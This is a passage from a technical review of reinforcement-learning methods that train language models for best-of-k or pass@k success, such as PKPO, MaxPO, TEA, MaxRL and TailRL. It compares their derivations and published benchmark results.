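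|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, leave-one-out baseline | 1 | 9.86 | −0.43 | −1.57 |
| Best minus second best | 8 | 9.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PKPO and RSPO | 2 | 9.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| PKPO and RSPO | 4 | 9.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| MaxPO | 2 | 9.71 | −0.57 | −1.52 |
| MaxPO | 4 | 9.43 | −0.86 | −1.43 |

(The update multiplies all advantages in a row by k/G, so the rows also differ in overall scale.)

Under MaxPO, the second-best response has a negative advantage even when the objective is expected reward, and its advantage becomes more negative as k grows, because a response with reward 1 adds little to a set that is likely to contain a 10. PKPO gives this response a positive score, but the two methods have the same expected gradient and differ only in noise. Optimising best-of-2 changes the relative advantages within this group very little. It mainly gives more weight to prompts and reward levels where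 success is rare.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel that effect. A simpler way to centre the advantages is to give each response the average best reward of the sets of k that contain it, then subtract the group mean. Takashiro and colleagues show that this yields MaxPO's advantages multiplied by (G − k)/G, a fixed factor that can be offset by adjusting the learning rate. One of the variants tested by Bagirov and colleagues then standardises these advantages. With pass/fail rewards, all successes have one value and all failures another, so standardising gives the same advantages as standardised GRPO, except that groups in which every set of k contains a success give no signal. In the example group, which has continuous rewards, the standardised advantages for k = 2 are 2.64, −0.16 and −0.41, compared with 2.63, −0.11 and −0.42 for GRPO.

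### Measured results

Training for the best of k has usually improved results when the model samples many responses and slightly or moderately reduced accuracy when it samples one. The table compares it with expected-reward training. Tang and colleagues ran the first test, Walder and Karkhanis the next two, and Takashiro and colleagues the last two.

| Model and test | Method | One response: expected reward | One response: best-of-k | Many responses: expected reward | Many responses: best-of-k |
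|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, competitive programming | Best minus second best, k = 8 | 26.2% | 20.6% | 39.8% (of 100) | 51.8% (of 100) |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | PKPO, k = 8 | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% (of 16) | 71.9% (of 16) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | PKPO, k = 8 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% (of 16) | 79.3% (of 16) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five mathematics benchmarks | MaxPO, k = 2 | 40.7% | 39.9% | 69.3% (of 256) | 74.3% (of 256) |
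| Llama-3.2-3B, five mathematics benchmarks | MaxPO, k = 2 | 22.4% | 21.8% | 62.1% (of 256) | 65.0% (of 256) |

PKPO's most striking result comes from the easier puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract pattern-finding, where training on expected reward made little progress. Gemma 2 9B solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once with expected-reward training and 84% with PKPO at k = 8. On new puzzles, pass@1 rose from 2.0% with expected-reward training to 26.7% with PKPO, so better exploration also improved single responses. Walder and Karkhanis averaged these figures over three runs, and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

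Their experiments also show the benefit of keeping k below the group size. They sampled 16 responses per prompt, so the method of Tang and colleagues had to treat all 16 as a single set and optimise the best of them. Although this objective matched the pass@16 measure exactly, the method scored 66.4% on the Gemma programming test, compared with 71.9% for PKPO with k = 8.

Takashiro and colleagues compared MaxPO with PKPO, using groups of 8 and k = 2. Average pass@256 on the five mathematics benchmarks rose from 70.6% with PKPO to 74.3% with MaxPO for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 63.5% to 65.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. Pass@1 also rose, by 2.7 and 1.7 percentage points, so MaxPO's better baseline recovered most of the pass@1 that PKPO had lost relative to GRPO.

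By the end of training, MaxPO's gradient variance on the Llama model was an estimated 77.4% lower than PKPO's. Takashiro and colleagues derived this figure from the running averages of gradients and squared gradients that the Adam optimiser stores, because measuring the variance directly would take too much computation. A small simulation, in which they could calculate the true gradient, supports the theory more directly. As they averaged more groups, the error shrank towards zero for PKPO and MaxPO but levelled off with the leave-one-out baseline.

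The programming experiments by Bagirov and colleagues are less favourable to PKPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with 8 responses per prompt and used the share of tests passed as the reward. The table shows the expected highest reward among 128 responses.

| Training | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | LiveBench | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.598 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.619 |
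| PKPO | 0.647 | 0.530 | 0.227 | 0.200 | 0.484 |
| Best-of-k, standardised | 0.693 | 0.579 | 0.280 | 0.229 | 0.673 |
| Best-of-k, corrected for repeated updates | 0.718 | 0.616 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.710 |

After training, PKPO scored below the untrained model on all five benchmarks. The standardised version beat PKPO on all five, which fits the argument for centring the advantages, although the two methods also use different divisors. The corrected version was significantly better than the next-best method on four of the benchmarks.

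However, the advantage over ordinary training is small. The corrected version reached 0.718 on CodeContests and 0.616 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.701 and 0.608 for GRPO with the same number of updates per batch. Ordinary training reached 0.627 on LiveCodeBench when Bagirov and colleagues extended it from one pass through the data to four.

### Choosing k in advance

A developer has to choose k before training, but users may draw a different number of responses. Zhang and colleagues, like Walder and Karkhanis, generally got the highest pass@k when they trained with the same k they measured. Training with a much smaller k can still help. Tang and colleagues trained with k = 8 and gained 12 percentage points at 100 responses, and MaxPO improved pass@256 with k = 2. TailRL avoids choosing a single k by combining the best-of-k gradients for every k.

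The value of k can also change during training. Walder and Karkhanis used k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model had about the same pass@1 as a model trained on expected reward throughout, and a higher pass@k for every k above 1.

### Prompts that usually succeed

The weight k(1 − p)^(k−1) shrinks quickly as the success rate p rises. With groups of 8 and k = 4, PKPO gets no signal from a group with six or more successes. On a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time, 96% of groups give no signal under PKPO, compared with 43% under expected-reward training.

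This is intended for the case where someone will draw k responses. Zhang and colleagues note that a policy with a 50% success rate has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing ten times in a row, so further training on that prompt has little value. But a strong model therefore gains little from best-of-k training on easy problems. Tang and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems, where its pass@4 was already about 90%. The same model gained more on HARP, a harder set.

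### Lower accuracy with one response

Noise is only part of the reason pass@1 falls in these experiments. With continuous rewards, mean reward and best-of-k can also have different optima, because a policy with a lower mean reward can have a higher best-of-k.

Walder and Karkhanis give an example in which the reward rises up to a limit and drops to zero beyond it. Only one of the k responses has to land just short of the limit, so as k grows, the best policy produces responses closer to it, even though more of them overshoot. Such a policy would be worse for someone who uses a single response.

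With pass/fail rewards, a policy that always succeeds is optimal for every k, so the conflict between pass@1 and pass@k comes from limited training and from parameters that all prompts share. Takashiro and colleagues found that raising k from 2 to 4 lowered pass@1 and raised pass@256 on both of their models. The ARC-AGI-1 results are an exception, probably because single-response training produced almost no learning signal.

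### Pass@k as a diagnostic or as an objective

A more fundamental objection is that pass@k may be useful for diagnosing a loss of variety but poorly suited to preventing it. With pass/fail rewards, the gradient on one prompt is

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

For a single prompt, the gradient of pass@k points in the same direction as the gradient of the ordinary success rate, so pass@k training does not favour a rare correct method over a common one. It also does not help where exploration matters most, because a group without a success gives no signal for any k.

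Changing the weights between prompts can still matter a great deal when all prompts share the same parameters. Expected-reward training keeps reinforcing solved problems, sometimes at the expense of unsolved ones, which *POPE* (2026) calls ray interference. Pass@k training gives solved problems less weight. Larger values of k kept the policy's output more varied in experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Walder and Karkhanis. In Walder and Karkhanis's experiments, the model also solved more of the training problems at least once.

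These results support pass@k as an objective for prompts that the policy already solves occasionally, but not as a method for discovering solutions that it almost never samples. The objection is also weaker for continuous rewards, where best-of-k changes the relative weights of different reward levels on the same prompt, and therefore the direction of the gradient.

### Why k cannot exceed the group size

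All these estimators need at least k responses per prompt, and MaxPO needs k + 1. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists for smaller groups. For pass/fail rewards with success rate p, the expected value of any quantity computed from G outcomes is a polynomial in p of degree at most G. Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, a polynomial of degree k, so when G is less than k, no such expected value can equal pass@k at every success rate.

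Eight rollouts contain too little information about the best of 128. A policy with a 0.1% success rate fails all eight with probability 99%, and one with a 1% success rate does so with probability 92%, yet their pass@128 rates are 12% and 72% respectively.

Zhang and colleagues describe a biased estimator that accepts any k. It substitutes the group's observed success rate for p, the true success rate, in the weight k(1 − p)^(k−1). This estimator is useless for k = 128 and groups of 8. Any success makes the observed rate at least 12.5%, so the weight is at most 128 × 0.875^127, or about 0.000006. If the true success rate is 1%, the correct weight is 35.7.

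Training with k = 8 instead is possible but targets different reward levels. Best-of-8 gives a weight of 3.8 to a threshold that 10% of responses exceed, although at least one of 128 responses will almost certainly exceed it. To target best-of-128 with eight rollouts, a method has to assume something about how the reward distribution continues above the highest reward in the group. Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA), which Li and colleagues tested against best-of-k estimators, assumes a Gaussian upper tail.

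## What the tests of tail extrapolation show

TEA fits a Gaussian tail to the highest rewards in a group and extrapolates from it to the best of N responses, where N is the deployment budget. Li and colleagues tested it on instruction following, using a learned reward model with continuous scores, and fitted the tail to the highest quarter of each group's rewards. In the main comparison, TEA scored higher than every other method, including standardised GRPO. But standardising alone accounted for much of TEA's gain over mean-centred GRPO. No experiment used fewer than 16 rollouts per prompt.

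### The main experiment

The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions. The policy wrote 64 responses to each training prompt, and a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored them. Each method trained for 450 steps with the same learning rate and KL penalty, so the methods differed only in how they turned rewards into advantages. TEA's target was the best of 128 responses. Prefix-TEA is a variant designed to reduce the bias in TEA's estimate.

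Every 25 training steps, Li and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 128 validation prompts and averaged the ten highest rewards per prompt. They kept the checkpoint with the highest average and used it to generate 256 responses to each of 250 held-out prompts, which they again scored with the reward model used in training. To estimate best-of-128, they split each prompt's 256 responses into two sets of 128 and averaged the highest reward from each set. They computed confidence intervals with a paired bootstrap, resampling the 250 prompts with replacement 1,000 times and recalculating the difference between two methods each time.

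| Training method | Best of 1 | Best of 8 | Best of 128 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred GRPO | −1.129 | 6.731 | 12.149 | 13.273 |
| Standardised GRPO | 0.448 | 7.690 | 13.124 | 14.207 |
| Best minus second best | −1.445 | 6.871 | 12.510 | 13.536 |
| Best-of-32, standardised | −1.633 | 6.609 | 12.193 | 13.233 |
| Prefix-TEA | 0.401 | 8.031 | 13.590 | 14.548 |
| TEA | 0.581 | 8.241 | 13.718 | 14.750 |

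At best-of-128, TEA scored 1.57 points higher than mean-centred GRPO, with a 95% interval of 1.31 to 1.82. Based on interpolation between the measured budgets, mean-centred GRPO would need about 360 responses to match TEA's best of 128, and standardised GRPO about 190.

Best minus second best was the strongest of the five test-time-aware baselines at this budget, with a score of 12.510. None of the five matched standardised GRPO's score at any budget from 1 to 256, and doubling the group to 128 rollouts for one of them didn't help. The comparison does not include MaxPO, which Takashiro and colleagues published a month after TEA, so TEA's lead over the best-of-k family may be smaller than it appears in the table.

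### The share that comes from standardising

Standardised GRPO gained 0.975 points over mean-centred GRPO at best-of-128, or 62% of TEA's gain. The share depends on the test prompts and the checkpoint. The share was 52% on a set of 500 prompts that includes the original 250, and 42% when Li and colleagues used the last checkpoint for every method.

The last comparison also shows that the selection rule disadvantaged mean-centred GRPO. The rule chose the step-100 checkpoint, which scored 12.334 on the 500 prompts, although the step-450 checkpoint scored 12.616. With the last checkpoints, TEA's gain over mean-centred GRPO shrinks from 1.34 to 0.99. TEA's lead over standardised GRPO is much steadier, at 0.59 on the 250 prompts, 0.64 on the 500, and 0.57 on the 500 with the last checkpoints. About 0.6 points is therefore a better estimate of what tail extrapolation adds than the headline 1.57.

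TEA also beat standardised GRPO on 63% of prompts at best-of-128 and lost on 36%, so a few unusual prompts don't explain its lead. But the bootstrap measures only variation between prompts. A second training run with a different random seed might give a different score, and the published tables contain one score per setting. Mean-centred GRPO's scores give a rough idea of the variation between runs. It scored 12.13 with groups of 16, 12.47 with groups of 32 and 12.15 with groups of 64. Since the scores don't rise steadily with group size, the 0.3-point difference may be mostly chance.

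Using the same settings for every method adds another uncertainty. A prompt's rewards had a standard deviation of about 5, judging by the distance between the average and the best of 128, so mean-centred advantages were about five times as large as standardised ones. The KL penalty had the same weight for both, so it restrained the standardised run more strongly relative to the reward. Some of the differences between methods may come from this and not from which responses each method reinforces. Only a separate search for the best settings of each method could rule that out.

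### A better average or a better tail

A method that improves every response equally also improves the best of 128. In the main experiment, TEA beat mean-centred GRPO by 1.71 points for a single response and 1.57 for the best of 128. The gap between the average response and the best of 128 was almost the same for both methods, at 13.1 points for TEA and 13.3 for GRPO. TEA moved the whole distribution upwards without widening it. Li and colleagues likewise describe a broad shift towards higher rewards.

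TEA's lead over standardised GRPO grew from 0.13 points for a single response to 0.55 for the best of 8 and 0.59 for the best of 128. This pattern is closer to what a tail method should produce, and it is the best evidence in the paper that TEA improves the upper tail specifically.

The other experiments each changed one part of the setup, using one of two other policies, the HH-helpful set of helpful-assistant dialogues, or a second Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B. They compared TEA only with mean-centred GRPO, and the table gives TEA's gain.

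| Setup | Best of 1 | Best of 8 | Best of 128 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | +1.71 | +1.51 | +1.57 | +1.48 |
| Qwen3-4B as the policy | +0.80 | +2.45 | +3.54 | +3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as the policy | +0.44 | +0.49 | +1.07 | +1.10 |
| HH-helpful prompts | +0.98 | +1.79 | +1.82 | +1.80 |
| Second reward model | +0.28 | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.21 |

With Qwen3-4B, the gain more than quadruples from one response to 128, so most of the gain at 128 comes from a wider distribution. With Llama-3.1-8B and with HH-helpful, the gain roughly doubles. These results are clearer evidence of an effect on the tail than the main experiment, but without a standardised run, it is unclear how much of that effect dividing by σ alone would have produced.

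TEA's result is weakest with the second reward model. That model's different scale, which Li and colleagues give as the reason for the smaller numbers, explains only part of the drop. As a share of the distance between mean-centred GRPO's average reward and its best-of-128 reward, TEA's gain at best-of-128 was 12% in the main experiment and 3% with the second reward model. At best-of-256, the interval for the gain with the second model included zero (−0.005 to 0.405).

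### Smaller groups and larger targets

The argument for TEA assumes that models are trained with few rollouts and deployed with many. Li and colleagues trained with groups of 16, 32 and 64 rollouts and sampled 512 responses per test prompt. TEA outperformed mean-centred GRPO in every combination they tested.

| Group size | Best of 128 | Best of 256 | Best of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +1.13 | +1.01 | +0.87 |
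| 32 | +1.39 | +1.50 | +1.43 |
| 64 | +1.57 | +1.48 | +1.52 |

With groups of 16, TEA scored 13.25 at best-of-128, more than mean-centred GRPO scored with groups of 64, using a quarter as many rollouts. But this comparison again leaves out standardised GRPO. With groups of 64, standardising raised GRPO's score by 0.98 at best-of-128 and 0.93 at best-of-256. If it helped as much with groups of 16, TEA would lead standardised GRPO by only about 0.15 and 0.08, too little to distinguish from chance with one run per method.

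The gain at group size 16 also falls as the deployment budget grows, from 1.13 at 128 responses to 0.87 at 512. Extrapolation from four rewards (the highest quarter of 16) seems to become less accurate as it extends further, although the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap.

TEA has a setting for its target budget. With groups of 64, 512 was a poor setting even for a developer who plans to draw 512 responses. At best-of-512, TEA gained 1.52 with a target of 128, 0.84 with a target of 256 and 0.46 with a target of 512. At best-of-128, TEA with a target of 256 gained 0.83, less than the 0.98 gained by standardised GRPO.

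Li and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance, and recommend treating the target as a general control on how strongly training emphasises the tail. That reading is sensible, but the effect is surprisingly large, since raising the target from 128 to 256 nearly halved the gain. Either TEA is very sensitive to the setting or the results vary a lot between runs, and both would make the lead over standardised GRPO less secure. The lowest of the three targets did best, so a target below 128 might do better still.

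Prefix-TEA combines four weighted estimates from parts of the group to cancel most of the bias. In the main experiment, it scored 0.13 points below TEA at best-of-128. On the 500 prompts with the last checkpoints, the two were practically tied, at 13.563 and 13.604.

These results don't justify the extra complexity. The lack of improvement probably has two causes. The weights range from −1.83 to 1.94, so they amplify noise while they cancel bias. The program also replaces negative advantages with zero before it combines the four estimates, and Li and colleagues' proof that the bias cancels doesn't cover this step.

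### An independent judge

The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would look better than it was. Li and colleagues therefore used a different model, DeepSeek-v4 Pro, as a judge. The Skywork model picked each method's best response out of 128, and DeepSeek-v4 Pro compared these in pairs, shown in random order, with instructions to put correctness ahead of length.

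The judge preferred TEA to mean-centred GRPO on 152 of the 250 prompts and to the strongest best-of-k baseline on 145. Both results are unlikely to be chance. Against standardised GRPO, TEA won 136 to 114, but a judge with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time. This is the only comparison that isolates TEA's contribution, and it is inconclusive when scored by the judge instead of the reward model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the judge preferred TEA to mean-centred GRPO by 137 to 113, which could also be chance.

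Length doesn't explain TEA's scores. Its responses were slightly shorter on average than those of either form of GRPO.

### Comparing update directions

Li and colleagues also measured directly whether TEA's updates point towards a better best-of-128. They took 512 stored responses per prompt from the untrained policy and treated their rewards as the complete reward distribution. For each response with reward r, they calculated

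A*(r) = E[max(r, M₁₂₇)] − E[M₁₂₈],

where Mₙ is the highest of n rewards drawn from that distribution. This is the advantage that best-of-128 training would assign with 512 rollouts to estimate it. Multiplying it by each response's log-probability gradient and adding up the results gives a reference gradient. They then computed the gradient that each method would produce from a small group and measured its cosine similarity to the reference. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. To save computation, they used only the gradients of the model's last layer block, which has about 61 million parameters, and averaged over 32 prompts and 5 random seeds.

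| Method | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred GRPO | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Best-of-G/2, standardised | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Best minus second best | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| TEA | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

TEA is closest to the reference at every group size. Mean-centred GRPO barely improves with more rollouts, as expected, because a larger group gives a more precise estimate of a different objective. With 16 rollouts, however, TEA is only slightly ahead of best minus second best.

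The diagnostic predicts the training results poorly. At G = 64, the standardised best-of-32 method had a cosine similarity of 0.49, compared with 0.18 for mean-centred GRPO, yet after training they scored 12.19 and 12.15 at best-of-128. The diagnostic doesn't include standardised GRPO, but on any single prompt its cosine similarity would equal that of mean-centred GRPO, because its divisor only rescales the update. After training, it still scored almost a full point higher than mean-centred GRPO. Evidently, either a good direction at the start of training matters less than the diagnostic suggests, or the balance between prompts and the scale of the updates matter more.

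### How far the Gaussian fit reaches

TEA assumes that the upper half of each prompt's reward distribution is Gaussian. To check this, Li and colleagues took the observed reward quantiles from the 80th to the 99th percentile for each of 500 prompts, plotted them against those of a standard Gaussian, and fitted a straight line. The median R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was about 0.98, and R² was at least 0.95 on 82–86% of prompts, depending on the policy.

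The range leaves out the quantiles that matter most for large budgets. The best response lies above the 99th percentile in 72% of sets of 128 responses and 99.4% of sets of 512, so the fit provides little evidence about the rewards that determine the best of 512. With 256 responses per prompt, only two or three lie above the 99th percentile, too few to check the shape there. The fit also omits the 50th to 80th percentiles, which the assumption includes.

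A high R² is also weak evidence, because quantiles always rise and almost any rising curve looks fairly straight over a short range. An exponential distribution has a much heavier tail than a Gaussian, but its exact quantiles at evenly spaced percentiles from the 80th to the 99th give an R² of about 0.99. A uniform distribution, which has a fixed maximum, gives about 0.92. The median of 0.98 is therefore not enough to distinguish a Gaussian tail from an exponential one.

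For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, extrapolating the fitted line underestimates the expected best-of-n. The line predicts 4.9 for best-of-128, where the true value is 5.4, and 5.8 for best-of-512, where the true value is 6.8.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026), gives better evidence for the Gaussian shape. They drew 5,000 responses from each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. Gaussians fitted to the top 20% of rewards had R² values of 0.9957 and 0.9989, and plots for nine more partial solutions looked similar. About 50 of each 5,000 responses lie above the 99th percentile, so this check reaches much further into the tail. But it covers only mathematics problems from the 2024 AIME and one policy scored by one reward model. It also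 supports a Gaussian shape for the top 20% of rewards, not the top half, and the lower parts of these distributions were clearly not Gaussian.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a scaling law from a model in which responses have Gaussian rewards, and the law fitted their experiments with an R² of 97–99%. But after examining 8,192 responses per prompt, they concluded that the rewards on a single prompt need not be Gaussian. A Gaussian model can therefore predict averages over many prompts well and still be wrong about individual prompts. This is a reason for caution about TEA, which applies its Gaussian assumption to each prompt separately.

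The assumption can fail when rewards come from a mixture of distributions. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models the rewards of correct and incorrect responses as two separate distributions. Even if both are Gaussian, the one with the larger variance eventually dominates the extreme tail. A curve fitted to the top quarter may then describe mostly one kind of response, while the best of 512 is usually the other kind.

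Rewards from program checkers can depart much further from the assumption. In the code-optimisation task of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 74.4% of the untrained model's rewrites failed, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Most of the top quarter of that distribution therefore has a speedup of 1, and those rewrites give no information about how fast the rare good programs are.

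Li and colleagues leave methods that adapt to the tail's shape, and an extension to pass/fail rewards, to future work. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) already estimates the tail's shape for each prompt, but it does so to choose among responses at deployment, not for training. It uses the Hill estimator, a standard method for heavy tails, and faces the same trade-off as TEA. Using only the most extreme rewards makes the estimate noisy, while including more of them brings in parts of the distribution that don't follow the assumed shape. With 16 rollouts, it is hard to avoid both problems.

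### Later work and groups of eight or fewer

No independent group seems to have published a replication or direct critique of TEA since it appeared in May 2026. Ramasubramanian and colleagues later compared TailRL with GRPO, RLOO and PKPO, but not with TEA. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) cites TEA, but its method for image generators, QUPO, combines best-of-k objectives for k below the group size and doesn't extrapolate.

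Their results suggest that the TEA experiments would benefit from a comparison with the untrained model. With the image generator SD3.5-M, a GRPO variant with standardised advantages raised the average score on a held-out benchmark from 0.180 to 0.219, but its best-of-128 score was 0.647, below the untrained model's 0.685. The best-of-N tables for TEA compare only trained models with one another, so they show which training method did best but not how much any of them improved on the untrained model at 128 or 512 responses.

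TEA's training runs and gradient diagnostic use groups no smaller than 16. Only other estimators have been tested with smaller groups. Takashiro and colleagues trained MaxPO with groups of 8, and the maze experiments of Ramasubramanian and colleagues include groups as small as 4. With groups of 8, TEA would fit its tail to only two rewards, and Li and colleagues prove limits on its error only for sufficiently large groups. A developer who trains with 8 rollouts per prompt would have to test TEA against standardised GRPO before relying on it.

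## Raising the probability of exceeding every reward threshold

Best-of-k estimators and TEA both need a target number of responses, and TEA also assumes a shape for the upper tail. MaxRL and TailRL, both published in 2026, avoid these choices by maximising the logarithm of a probability. This is the probability of success in MaxRL, which applies to pass/fail rewards, and the probability of exceeding each reward threshold in TailRL, which applies to continuous rewards.

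### The logarithm of the success rate

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning. An image classifier learns by maximising the log-probability of the correct label. A language model solving a mathematics problem also has a probability of being correct, p, which is the total probability of all responses the checker would accept. The paper's method, MaxRL, maximises the average of log p over prompts, whereas expected-reward training maximises the average of p.

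By the chain rule,

∇log p = ∇p / p,

so MaxRL weights each prompt by one over its success rate. A prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time has a weight of 100, and a prompt that it solves half the time has a weight of 2. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% is worth exactly as much as raising one from 50% to 100%.

The training program doesn't know p, but it doesn't need to. For pass/fail rewards, ∇p is the average of R(y) ∇log π(y) over all responses. Dividing by the share of responses that succeed leaves the average over the successes alone:

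∇p / p = E[∇log π(y) | y succeeds].

If c of the G rollouts in a group succeed, the program adds up the log-probability gradients of the successes and divides by c. REINFORCE divides the same sum by G. A group without a success causes no update.

Dividing by c changes the objective. In any group with at least one success, the successes are independent draws from the policy's successful responses, so their average gradient has an expected value of ∇p/p. A group contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G, so the expected update is

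([1 − (1 − p)^G] / p) ∇p = [1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(G−1)] ∇p.

The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p, which means that each term on the right is a pass@k gradient divided by k:

expected update = Σ (1/k) ∇pass@k, for k from 1 to G.

The estimator is therefore unbiased for a truncated objective, which is the sum of pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3, and so on up to pass@G. With a single rollout, this objective is the ordinary expected reward, and it approaches log p as the group grows.

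The table compares the weight φ′(p) that each objective gives to a prompt.

| Success rate | Expected reward | Standardised GRPO, very large groups | Best-of-8 | MaxRL, G = 8 | MaxRL, G = 128 | MaxRL, unlimited G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 31.6 | 7.94 | 7.97 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 7.46 | 7.73 | 72.4 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.33 | 3.83 | 5.70 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.00 | 0.06 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
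| 90% | 1 | 3.33 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

With groups of 8, MaxRL gives rare successes about the same weight as best-of-8 does, but unlike best-of-8, it still learns from prompts that the policy already solves half the time. The weight in standardised GRPO rises again above a success rate of 50%. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this extra weight on easy prompts contributes to the decline in pass@k during GRPO training, but they did not test this separately.

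*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MaxRL as imitation, because each update trains the policy to reproduce its own successful responses. With a finite group, the policy still imitates the same responses, but each prompt's weight is multiplied by the probability that the group contains a success. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tries to even out these probabilities by moving rollouts between prompts within a fixed budget. With repeated sampling, this solved more problems than plain MaxRL, both on mazes and in mathematics. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) generalises the MaxRL objective while keeping its exact match with a finite-group estimator.

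In practice, the program also subtracts the group mean μ to reduce noise, so the advantage becomes

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / μ.

This is GRPO with the mean reward as the divisor instead of the standard deviation. In a group of eight with one success, the success gets an advantage of 7 and each failure gets −1. With seven successes, each success gets 0.14 and the failure gets −1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the resulting update, which is the share of failures times the difference between the average gradients of successes and failures. The multiplier is therefore 0.875 for one success in eight and 0.125 for seven, while standardised GRPO uses 0.33 in both cases.

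Subtracting the mean has a small drawback. Because the program skips groups without a success, the sum stops at pass@(G − 1), so with groups of 2, MaxRL is the same as expected-reward training.

### Results with pass/fail rewards

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also maximise log p exactly. With enough rollouts, MaxRL closely followed exact training, whereas REINFORCE made almost no progress from a low initial success rate.

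They then trained a model with 3 million parameters to find paths through a million mazes. For every number of test samples they measured, RLOO with 128 rollouts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16.

In an experiment that trained a 360-million-parameter model for 50 passes over GSM8K, MaxRL improved more slowly at first than GRPO and RLOO. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them after about 30. By then their pass@k had fallen well below the untrained model's, while MaxRL's stayed above it for a large part of the run. A developer who stops after a few passes would see little of this benefit.

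The largest runs used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics problems and groups of 16 rollouts. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1. Its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. With a perfect checker to pick out the correct answer, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO.

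With 4,096 responses to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 27 after MaxRL training, 23 after GRPO and 23 without training. Tajwar and colleagues take this as a sign of new abilities. The evidence is weak, because the three problems that only the MaxRL model solved yielded 15 correct responses out of 12,288. Some of these could be lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The 15 responses were also much less probable under the untrained model than that model's own incorrect responses, but a model nearly always assigns higher probability to text it wrote itself.

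The comparison with PKPO is more informative. Here PKPO optimised pass@16 directly.

| Task and method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, PKPO with k = 16 | 74.5% | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| Mazes, MaxRL | 84.4% | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| GSM8K, PKPO with k = 16 | 30.7% | 53.6% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K, MaxRL | 33.2% | 60.3% | 75.0% |

MaxRL had the higher pass@16 on both tasks, even though only PKPO targeted it. This is probably because PKPO with k = 16 gives a prompt with a 50% success rate a weight of only 0.0005, so training on such prompts nearly stops. PKPO came closer to MaxRL on the 4-billion-parameter model, with k set to 4, 8 or 16, and MaxRL's lead there was clearest on the two hardest benchmarks.

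### Treating every threshold as a pass/fail test

A developer with a continuous reward could choose a cut-off, count rewards above it as successes and use MaxRL. Ramasubramanian and colleagues tried this on the task of drawing a box around an object in a photograph. The reward, from 0 to 1, is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one. The table gives the approximate share of test images on which the box exceeded each level of overlap.

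| Training | Overlap above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL, success means overlap above 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| MaxRL, success means overlap above 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| TailRL, continuous reward | 78% | 63% | 39% |

Training with each cut-off produced a model that did well up to that level and poorly beyond it, because a barely acceptable box received the same reward as a perfect one. Larger groups didn't help, because the pass/fail reward still didn't distinguish between the two.

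Tajwar and colleagues tested a different extension, which maximises the logarithm of the expected reward. Its advantages are still (Rᵢ − μ)/μ, but the rewards are continuous. It outperformed GRPO on a maze task where shorter routes earned more reward. However, dividing by μ rescales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so all thresholds on the same prompt still have equal weight.

TailRL applies the logarithm at each threshold separately. For rewards between 0 and 1, the objective is

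J = ∫₀¹ log p(τ) dτ,

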